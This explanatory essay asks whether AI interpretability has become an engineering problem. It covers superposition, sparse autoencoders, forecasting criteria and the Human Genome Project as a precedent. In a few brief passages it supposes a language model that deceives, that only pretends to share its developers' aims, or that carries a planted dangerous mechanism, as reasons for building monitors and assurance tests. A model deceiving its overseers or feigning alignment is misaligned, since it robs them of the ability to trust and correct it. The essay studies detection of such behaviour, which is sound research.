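# Judging claims that the remaining obstacles to AI interpretability are just engineering

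## The claim that interpretability is now an engineering problem

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model learns its abilities from data, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Anyone with access to the model can inspect every arithmetic step inside it, but the steps alone do not explain why it gives one answer rather than another. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that interpretability was impossible.

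In October 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short announcement of a new result, said that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The same month, Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher and one of the first to study the insides of neural networks systematically, called it "primarily an engineering problem".

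The two statements differ in scope. Anthropic was writing about the next obstacle, which it identified as scaling a method that had worked on a very small model to frontier models many times larger. A later obstacle could still be something other than engineering. Olah's phrase has no "next" in it, so it covers the remaining work more generally, but "primarily" implies that some of that work is not engineering, and he did not say how much. Neither statement included a date or a description of what researchers would have to know about a model before they could call it interpreted.

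Olah thought interpretability would need more than one success. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) treated scalability as a separate challenge from the one his team was then working on. He later told the New York Times that lots of other challenges lay ahead. A commenter on *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* quotes that remark to correct the much bolder claim that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box issue. Anthropic's researchers had not made that claim, and a forecaster should not hold them to it.

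### Why superposition had looked like a dead end

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others. In a common design called ReLU, it then outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each piece of text, which one can picture together as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

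If every neuron stood for one thing, interpretability would be tedious but straightforward, because researchers could go through the neurons and write down what activates each one. Some neurons in image models do work this way, but such neurons seem rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and in 2023 they mostly thought neurons were the wrong unit to study, though some claimed in 2026 that neurons can be read directly.

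The favoured explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the model is thought to represent. Its direction is the vector added to the activations when the feature is present. Training determines these directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they need not line up with individual neurons.

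*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose two neurons represent three colours. Red gets the arrow (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A dark red of strength 1/3 produces the activations (1/3, 0). Salmon, with red at full strength and green and blue at 2/3 each, also produces (1/3, 0), because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. Nobody could tell from the activations alone which colour went in.

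The ambiguity goes away if no more than two of the three colours ever occur together. Then (1/3, 0) can only mean dark red, but the network can no longer represent salmon or white. Researchers call this condition sparsity, meaning that only a few of the features a network can represent are active on any one input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, a simple one-step procedure will very probably identify the active features when their expected number is at most of order d/log n. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features is more demanding, and for the best-arranged directions it holds for up to order √d active features. Both results assume that we already know the directions, which we don't for a real model.

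Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but the toy model did reproduce the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons seen in real networks.

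Elhage and colleagues cared about the question because of safety. A list of every feature a model has would greatly help to show that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. If each neuron represented one feature, a list of the neurons would be enough, but under superposition nobody has the list of features or knows how long it is. Superposition also makes simpler checks unreliable. If one compares a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, unrelated features can make them look similar because the features' directions overlap. Even with a full list, one would still have to show that the model's deception feature plays no part in certain computations, because, as they point out in a note, a model that represents the world will need some representation of deception.

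In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. One response was to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on this but gave up, for a reason they could demonstrate with one neuron. Suppose that four features never occur together, that each calls for a different next word, and that the neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower in the second case even though the example involves no superposition. Ordinary language-model training therefore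 favours polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, so the team turned to finding the feature directions after training, without changing the model.

Elhage and colleagues had already called that route a "major engineering challenge" in September 2022. For a truly large model, they imagined breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of words into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. So the word "engineering" was not new in October 2023, but until then the field had lacked good evidence that the effort would find anything worthwhile.

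### How dictionary learning works

Dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list. Bricken and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations for one input, **d**ᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a fixed offset. There are more directions than neurons, but for any one input nearly all the fᵢ should be zero.

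Both the directions and the strengths are unknown at the outset. Even with the directions in hand, finding the sparsest set of strengths exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The usual shortcut is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It works in two steps. An encoder estimates the strengths, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

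$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The columns of the decoder matrix W_d are the feature directions, so after training that matrix is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to reduce the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

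The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. A high λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. People or other language models work out what each feature means afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

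Suppose the activations in the three-colour example are (1/3, 0) and λ is 0.1. The dark red recipe has strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and the salmon recipe has strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero for each. The penalty is 0.1 × 1/3, about 0.03, for dark red and 0.1 × 7/3, about 0.23, for salmon, so training pushes towards dark red. An encoder that only measures how far the activations point along each colour's arrow gets 1/3 for red and −1/6 each for green and blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths, (1/3, 0, 0).

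The same encoder does worse when two colours are present. Red and green at full strength give (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right colours at half their true strength. Other weights would fix this case, but no single setting gets every one-colour and two-colour input exactly right, because the encoder makes only one pass and cannot revise its first estimate.

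Bricken and colleagues knowingly chose a weak method, the sparse autoencoder, for two reasons. It can handle billions of examples, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that stronger algorithms might find features that the model itself can't use. An autoencoder resembles a layer of a language model closely enough that the model can probably recover any feature the autoencoder can.

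### What the 2023 experiment found

The October 2023 claim rested mainly on one experiment. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer language model on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The model's main processing block had 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on about 8 billion vectors of these neurons' activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed the dictionary with 4,096 features, and they excluded 168 features that never fired and another 292 that fired extremely rarely from their later analysis.

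The researchers examined a few features closely. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% when the feature fires strongly and falls to 25% when it barely fires. Switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches the feature; the nearest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random starting point, its dictionary contained a nearly identical Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

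These were easy cases, picked because a computer can recognise Arabic script. To judge the typical feature, one of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small and the scorer was not independent. An automated test also favoured features. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used it to pick out the words that the feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable, although more than half fell into a cluster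 that almost never fired.

To estimate how much of the layer the dictionary had captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and a run with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They advised treating these numbers with considerable caution, because each further gain probably requires more features than the last and some of the features counted may not be clean.

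This is strong evidence that the method finds real structure in a very small model. It is much weaker evidence about large ones, and the paper's claims are more cautious than those in the accompanying announcement. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a large part of the agenda now depended on solving a "difficult engineering and scaling problem". But in the same list of future work, they named at least one other "fundamental barrier" that would remain even if autoencoders fully solved superposition. This was the problem of getting from a huge number of small findings to an understanding of the whole model. They had also looked for a simple measure of a dictionary's quality and found none that satisfied them.

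### Why the label matters to a forecaster

An engineering obstacle is one that known methods would remove, given more money, labour and refinement. A fundamental obstacle needs a new idea, a better-defined target, or a way round a proven or physical limit. The distinction matters for forecasting because the two respond very differently to spending. If the obstacle is engineering, a forecaster can estimate a rough date from the work remaining, the growth of budgets and teams, and the progress made in each round of work so far. If a new idea is needed, doubling the budget funds more attempts, but nobody can say how many it will take.

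In 2023, researchers could already estimate the size or cost of some of the remaining work. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model under study. They also estimated that a better test of their explanations, in which a language model simulates every feature from its written description, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens at the prices of the time. Other parts were ordinary systems work. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, the early autoencoders fitted on one graphics processor, but those for commercial models needed many, so the team had to work out how to divide the parameters among the processors.

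Anthropic staffed the work accordingly, hiring ten people for its interpretability team during 2023. By the April 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, the team had 17 members, out of perhaps 50 people working full time on such research anywhere. That issue treats dictionary learning as a standard machine-learning problem with scaling laws, which are regular relationships between computing power and loss. The computing power needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so researchers can run small experiments, fit a curve and extrapolate to a large run before starting it. The team welcomed any change to the training recipe that reliably cut the loss by 1%.

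The curve can be used to forecast the loss, at least for a while, but the loss only measures how well a sparse sum of directions reconstructs the activations. Anthropic warned in the same issue that the link between a lower loss and more useful features is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale. A forecaster who relies on such a curve to conclude that interpretability is now an engineering problem is also assuming that lower loss will keep bringing more useful features.

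## How to restate the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "What remains is just engineering" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies which obstacle it refers to, what the interpretability is for, what standard the interpretability has to meet, what resources people may spend, and what the deadline is. Without those details, two people could agree about every experiment in interpretability and still disagree about the claim. One might take it to mean that a well-funded lab can now extract millions of readable features from a commercial model, while the other might take it to mean that the lab can go on to prove the model safe.

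Anthropic named scaling as the obstacle but was less definite about the use. Its 2023 announcement opens with the complaint that opaque models are hard to diagnose, fix and certify as safe, but ends with only the hope that features will let Anthropic monitor and steer models from the inside. Readers who took "engineering" to cover certification were adding to Anthropic's claim.

The choice of standard can turn a near-success into a failure. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary preserved 94.5% of its layer's contribution, which seems nearly complete. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suggests a harsher standard. He would put the dictionary's reconstruction into the model, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts only that well. The best result he knew of came from an autoencoder with 16 million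 features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. It scored 0.1, meaning that GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A small rise in loss (prediction error) can correspond to such a large drop because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. For example, if a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%, a reconstruction that raises the loss by about 12% cancels the whole improvement.

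The claim also needs a budget and a date. With unlimited money, nearly every obstacle that isn't impossible to overcome would count as engineering. It makes sense to state the budget as a share of the model's own training cost, since a large autoencoder could cost more to train than the model under study. A date makes it possible for the claim to turn out false. It also specifies which models the claim covers, which matters because a full explanation of a 2023 model would be of limited use if the models of 2030 work differently.

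### Discovery, monitoring and assurance

The use needs the most care, because a tool that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. Three uses cover most of what people want from interpretability.

Discovery means using interpretability to suggest what a model may be doing, then checking those suggestions with other methods. It can be useful even when many of the suggestions are wrong. If three in ten are right, the researcher still learns three things after wasting some time on the others. But the tool has to work better than easier ways of getting suggestions. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, notes that in an auditing game, an exercise in which teams look for a hidden flaw in a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to looking inside the model.

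Monitoring means reliably flagging a named kind of internal state while a model is in use. Error rates matter a great deal. If one conversation in 10,000 involves the state, a monitor that catches 99% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real one. But a monitor doesn't require an explanation of the rest of the model. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations using labelled examples) did surprisingly well and beat the probes built on sparse autoencoders. Marks would not count that as a success for interpretability, because nobody had to understand anything about the direction the probe found. A question about monitoring therefore has to specify whether probes count.

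Assurance means showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism of a given kind. Amodei has described the strongest version, a kind of MRI precise enough to fully reveal a model's inner workings. Assurance is a claim about the whole model, so explaining 99% of it is not enough, because the mechanism could be in the other 1%.

### Whether a partial explanation is worth much

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability must be exhaustive to be worth much, which affects how demanding a forecaster's test should be. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it must, because much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the situations in which something goes wrong. An explanation that captures the general pattern but drops the exceptions therefore omits what a safety team most needs. In *How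 useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought that current work explained so little of models' performance that it was probably far from useful, though he granted that a new field can become useful slowly.

Marks thinks nearly the reverse, that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. His favourite case is a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what it expects them to believe. As long as the people are right, both mechanisms produce the same answers, so no amount of such data will separate them, but a rough look inside the model might. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.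 Smith and colleagues also think that a decent approximation might be enough to debug strange failures or catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, so they decided to look for something useful that autoencoders could already do and simpler methods could not.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) still wants full understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than any person can hold, and even a perfect answer to one narrow question requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, has also moved away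 from this goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he argues for work that researchers can check on today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

Much of this dispute depends on how usefulness grows with completeness. For discovery it probably grows smoothly, so Marks's argument holds: a tool that will one day give excellent leads should give some decent ones now. Monitoring is similar, provided that the tool captures the state of interest. For assurance, most of the value arrives near the end, so today's lack of benefits and today's steady progress are both weaker evidence about eventual success. Greenblatt's complaint about unexplained performance is most damaging for assurance.

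### Four kinds of fundamental obstacle

People call an obstacle fundamental for at least four different reasons.

The clearest example of an obstacle that engineering can't remove is a proven or physical limit. In the three-colour example, no budget would let researchers tell dark red from salmon using the activations alone. But a limit matters only if it prevents the intended use. Researchers still train autoencoders even though finding the sparsest description is NP-hard, because they can accept an approximate answer.

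Even without a theorem, requirements that grow too fast can have the same effect. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, using 32 times as many features cut the missing share of the layer's contribution from 21% to 5.5%. Two runs are a poor basis for a curve, but if that rate held, getting the share down to 1% would take about 11 million features, and 0.1% would take about 4 billion, all for a layer of 512 neurons. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a general form of the worry, that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain until nobody can use them. Its reply is that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. That is a good reason to expect measurements to be easy and plentiful, but not much of a reason to expect short explanations.

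A missing concept is harder to spot. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes physicists who recorded peaks in electron scattering before anyone knew what the peaks meant. The peaks became a measure of the electron's wavelength only after a theory predicted that matter behaves like a wave, and even then the experimenters had to redesign their apparatus. Better recordings would not have supplied the theory. Researchers who labelled neurons one by one before they had the idea of superposition may have been in a similar position.

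The remaining kind of obstacle is a target that nobody has defined. Smith and colleagues point out that we have no list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, and they doubt that one exists. With more money, researchers can extract more features, but they still won't know whether those are the right ones.

Outsiders can read a theorem or a bill for computing power, but no similar record shows that a concept is missing or a target is undefined. Kuhn's account of ordinary research helps explain why the people closest to the work can overlook these problems.

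### Research as puzzle-solving

Kuhn thought that most scientists, most of the time, solve puzzles, by which he meant problems with an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. The solver of a jigsaw, for example, has to use every piece, plain side down, and fit them together without forcing, so a child who scatters the pieces into a pretty picture has not solved it. Pieces drawn at random from two different boxes are not a puzzle, because they may have no solution, and Kuhn put a cure for cancer in the same class.

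The assurance comes from what Kuhn called a paradigm. In the narrower sense explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm is an admired piece of past work that suggests new problems and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging the answers. Researchers who share a paradigm pick problems they can expect to solve. Kuhn thought this was one reason normal science seems to move so fast, and he warned that a paradigm can also "insulate" a field from important problems that its tools cannot express. In dictionary learning, for example, researchers who find a feature too coarse might try a bigger dictionary, but nothing in the loss curve would suggest that features were the wrong thing to look for.

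A long run of failures doesn't prove that a concept is missing. For much of the eighteenth century, mathematicians could not derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws. An observer who said in 1740 that the remaining work was a matter of technique would have been right, even though the evidence seemed to point the other way.

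It is unclear whether interpretability has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes immature fields as ones in which rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and interpretability researchers still do a lot of that. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. Several Anthropic researchers co-wrote the paper, so this is not only the opinion of outsiders.

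### Three rules for technological fixes

The published criteria closest to a forecaster's question come from science policy. In "Three Rules for Technological Fixes" (*Nature*, December 2008), Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson compared vaccination, where research has achieved a great deal, with the teaching of reading, where they found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, an ASU News article from Sarewitz's university, Arizona State, sets out the rules.

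Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine acts on nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The effectiveness of vaccines is hard to dispute, even though they have always had opponents. The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and it gave later research something to build on. When a problem doesn't meet these rules, Sarewitz and Nelson think funders should describe the research as exploration, with a significant chance of failure and success possible only in the long term.

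Dictionary learning does fairly well on the technical core criterion, since many teams now train sparse autoencoders by much the same recipe. It does worse on the cause and effect criterion, because a list of features protects nobody until someone reads it, decides what it means and acts on it. Sarewitz and Nelson expect improvement to be far harder when knowledge has to pass through training, organizations and policy.

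*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz) concludes that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory to draw on and no standard core to improve. The paper still recommends the rules for screening out unpromising routes. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the formula that combines the scores must return zero if any score is zero. Multiplying the scores meets this condition. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6, but their product is about 0.07. The product suits forecasting better than the average, because strength on two rules does little to make up for a serious failure on the third. Volta's battery is a reason to treat such a failure as a large reduction in the odds of success rather than as proof that success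 is impossible.

### The five tests

The five tests in the table are this reference's own synthesis. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote about social problems and Kuhn about the history of science, and none of them offered a checklist for claims of this kind.

| Test | What has to be true | What to suspect if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Someone has done it once, for the same use, even if only on a small scale or at great expense | Any of the four kinds of obstacle |
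| Measure | Researchers agree on a number that tracks the goal | An undefined target |
| Trend | The number improves with things that money can buy, and should reach the required level at an affordable price | A cost that grows too fast |
| Diagnosis | Researchers know what causes the shortfalls and how to remedy each cause | A missing concept |
| No known bar | Nobody knows of a theorem or physical limit that rules out the required level | A proven or physical limit |

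The demonstration test combines Kuhn's assured solution with the rule about an existing core. It specifies "for the same use" because a success at discovery does not show that assurance is possible. The measure test comes from the rule about uncontroversial criteria and from Kuhn's requirement that a puzzle have rules for its solution. The diagnosis test is a version of the cause-and-effect rule, applied to the tool's failures. The trend test draws on the idea of steady improvement to a core but also counts the resources the improvement takes, which Sarewitz and Nelson's rules do not. The test for a known bar follows from the definition of a fundamental obstacle. Engineers also have degree-of-difficulty scales, which rate how hard the remaining work will be, but a single rating does not separate the reasons for the difficulty.

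The measure and trend tests can be hard to satisfy together. Gao accepts that nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but he argues that researchers can still measure progress, as they did with AI capabilities long before anyone agreed on what general intelligence meant. One of his measures replaces a model's real activations with ones simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still performs. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker ones. The strict measures track the goal but show no trend. The weaker ones may show a trend, but because they track the goal less well, a forecaster should not use that trend to predict progress on the strict measures.

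### Rewriting Olah's sentence

Olah's phrase "primarily an engineering problem" covers more than the next obstacle. In each question below, "the obstacle" therefore means everything between the methods available in December 2026 and the stated result. The thresholds are examples, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

- Discovery: by the end of 2027, in a public contest with at least 100 trials on each side, will teams that can look inside a commercial-scale model find a planted flaw at least 20 percentage points more often than equally skilled teams that can use everything else, including the training data? All preparation must cost less than 1% of what the model cost to train.
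- Monitoring: by the end of 2028, will an outside tester confirm that a monitor reading a leading model's activations catches at least 95% of conversations in which the model registers that the user intends harm, and wrongly flags at most one in 10,000 of the others? The test must include kinds of attack that the monitor's builders did not train it on, the monitor must add less than 5% to running costs, and a probe counts only if its builders can explain what it responds to.
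- Assurance: by the end of 2030, will researchers have an explanation of a then-current leading model that scores at least 0.9 on Bushnaq's yardstick, and will a team using it pick out all 100 altered copies in which outsiders have planted a dangerous mechanism, while clearing at least 90 of 100 harmless copies? The work must cost no more than training the model did.

The false-alarm limit in the monitoring question comes from the earlier arithmetic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the limit allows about one false alarm for each real one. The question is about harmful intent because testers can write the requests themselves and so know which ones are meant to be harmful, although they would still have to check that the model had registered the intent. Deception by the model would matter more, but testers would first need cases where they knew whether the model was being deceptive.

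Answering the assurance question is still easier than providing assurance. A team that finds all 100 planted mechanisms could have a true miss rate of almost 3%, since a method that misses 3% of mechanisms would find all 100 in about one test in twenty. The test also can't cover mechanisms that nobody thought to plant. A better question would require a better definition of the target, which is some evidence that the obstacle to assurance is not only engineering.

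A yes to one of these questions would not by itself prove Olah right, because success might come from an idea that nobody had in 2026, which would mean the obstacle had been fundamental. A no could simply mean that nobody paid for a serious attempt. The forecaster should therefore list the known methods when the question opens and make the question conditional on someone spending the stated budget. "Primarily" can then be taken to mean that success, if it comes, will more likely than not come from a method on the list.

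## Past projects where the remaining work was engineering

Before relying on the five tests, a forecaster should check that the tests would have given sensible answers about past projects. The Human Genome Project, the gravitational-wave detector LIGO and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing computer chips, all reached their stated goals mainly by improving existing methods. Because all three succeeded, we can't use them to estimate how often a claim that only engineering remains turns out to be right, but we can see what the evidence looked like years before the result and how far it would have helped anyone predict a date or a cost.

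### The Human Genome Project

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which can be written as a string of four letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a base. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and sequencing it means reading those letters in order. When scientists first seriously discussed doing this, in 1985, many thought the idea crazy or at best premature, as Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who later helped run the project, recall in *The Human Genome Project*. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. He would have been about right if the technology had stayed at its 1985 level, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology.

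In the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a committee of biologists recommended that the United States spend $200 million a year for 15 years on the project. The committee accepted that the necessary technology did not exist yet, but claimed that the broad outlines of how to develop it were clear. It advised against large-scale sequencing for the time being and recommended starting with pilot projects of about a million letters of DNA. It said the full job would need two successive fivefold improvements in sequencing technology.

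Human genome sequencing passed the demonstration test in 1988. Researchers had already sequenced a continuous stretch of 150,000 letters of human DNA around the growth hormone gene. That was only one part in 20,000 of the genome, but the task and the material were the same. There was also a measure everyone could accept, the cost of a finished letter at a given error rate. The committee set the maximum error rate at one in 1,000 letters, which most careful laboratories could already achieve, and suggested that an independent unit re-sequence samples of everyone's work.

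The trend in sequencing costs was less clear. Sequencing cost $1 to $2 a letter, and the committee had no curve showing how fast that price was falling, only a list of prototypes. One was a Japanese project that aimed to sequence a million letters a day for about $0.20 each, excluding the substantial cost of preparing the DNA. But the project did not depend entirely on the new machines. A skilled worker who cost $100,000 a year could produce at most 100,000 finished letters a year. At that rate, the whole genome would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion, the same as the proposed budget for the entire project. If the new machines had fallen short, the project would have cost more or taken longer, but it would still have had a way to read most of the genome.

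For the diagnosis test, the committee examined each step of the process. The gels that sorted DNA fragments by size could resolve only 250 to 500 letters at a time, and people read the results off X-ray film by eye. The slowest step seemed to be subcloning, cutting the DNA into small pieces and copying each one, which nobody had automated. Several groups were working on remedies, though experts disagreed about whether better versions of the existing machines would be enough. The committee knew of nothing that made the job impossible, but it left the pilot projects to find out whether repetitive stretches of DNA would make it hard to fit the pieces together, and whether some stretches were impossible to clone.

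The test results were mostly favourable, but they left some doubt about the trend and a specific worry about repeats. The people involved felt less sure than this suggests. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee, said in 2003 that in 1988 its members had not been certain that 99.9% accuracy was possible, or that anyone could produce continuous sequence over millions of letters.

The Human Genome Project officially began in 1990. Its plan, the National Institutes of Health and U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), kept the budget of about $200 million a year and set a target sequencing cost of $0.50 per DNA letter for the first five years. *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) moved the deadline from 2005 to 2003. Only months later, in February 1999, the centres had finished less than 15% of the genome. Anyone who extrapolated from that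 share would have predicted a very long delay.

Most of the early effort in the Human Genome Project had gone into the method, and the automation, software and instruments were nearly ready when the project's leaders asked the sequencing centres to increase their output tenfold within months. Nearly every previous attempt to do more than double or triple output in a year had failed, and the new sequencing machines worked badly at first. Collins and colleagues report that by January 2000 the 20 centres together were sequencing 1,000 letters of DNA a second, whereas the best laboratories of the mid-1980s sequenced about 1,000 a day. The chemistry was still largely a refined version of a technique from 1977.

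In April 2003 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) announced that the Human Genome Project had met all its goals. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the project finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion Congress had been told to expect. The money arrived later than the committee had planned, and annual funding kept growing instead of staying flat. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* lists American spending of $135 million in 1991, $223 million in 1995 and $437 million in 2003.

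By November 2002 a finished letter cost less than 9 cents. Cutting the 1988 price of $1 to $2 fivefold twice would have brought it to 4 to 8 cents, so the committee's estimate of the improvement needed was close to what the project achieved. Baltimore's forecast failed because he assumed the technology would stay the same.

### The part that waited until 2022

The 1988 committee wanted the complete sequence, but the project eventually met a narrower goal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives that goal as 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, at 99.99% accuracy, and the centres reached 99%. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* explained openly in 1998 that "completed" would mean the DNA that existing technology could stably clone and sequence, and that the highly repetitive regions in the middle of chromosomes would probably have to wait. In 2003 NHGRI counted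 fewer than 400 remaining gaps in the gene-containing part and thought that closing them would require new technologies, because an industrial-scale effort with the old ones would not be enough.

A shredded book shows why repeats are a problem. Suppose a chapter of 45,000 letters appears 40 times in a row, with a few misprints in each copy, and somebody shreds the book into scraps of 500 letters. Counting the scraps gives a rough idea of how many copies there were. But most scraps fit equally well into any copy, so nobody can work out which misprints occurred together or what order the copies came in. More scraps of the same length don't help, because different originals produce the same data, as with dark red and salmon in the three-colour example. Human DNA contains near-identical units of about 45,000 letters, repeated hundreds of times. The project's cloning method made the problem worse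 because it tended to under-represent repetitive DNA.

Reading longer stretches of DNA helps. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, combined two newer kinds of sequencing machine. One read about 20,000 letters at a time with an error rate of 0.1%, accurate enough to tell slightly different copies apart. The other made more errors but read over 100,000 letters at a time, enough to span many of the repeats. The team also chose a cell line in which the two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, so, as *Beyond the Human Genome Project* explains, they didn't have to distinguish a repeat from the same passage inherited from the other parent.

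Nurk and colleagues' sequence filled in the missing 8% of the genome and added nearly 200 million letters, including 99 genes they predicted would code for proteins. It still had no Y chromosome. In three of the five arrays of 45,000-letter units, even the longest reads were too short to determine the order of the units, so the team inserted an artificial arrangement with roughly the right number of copies.

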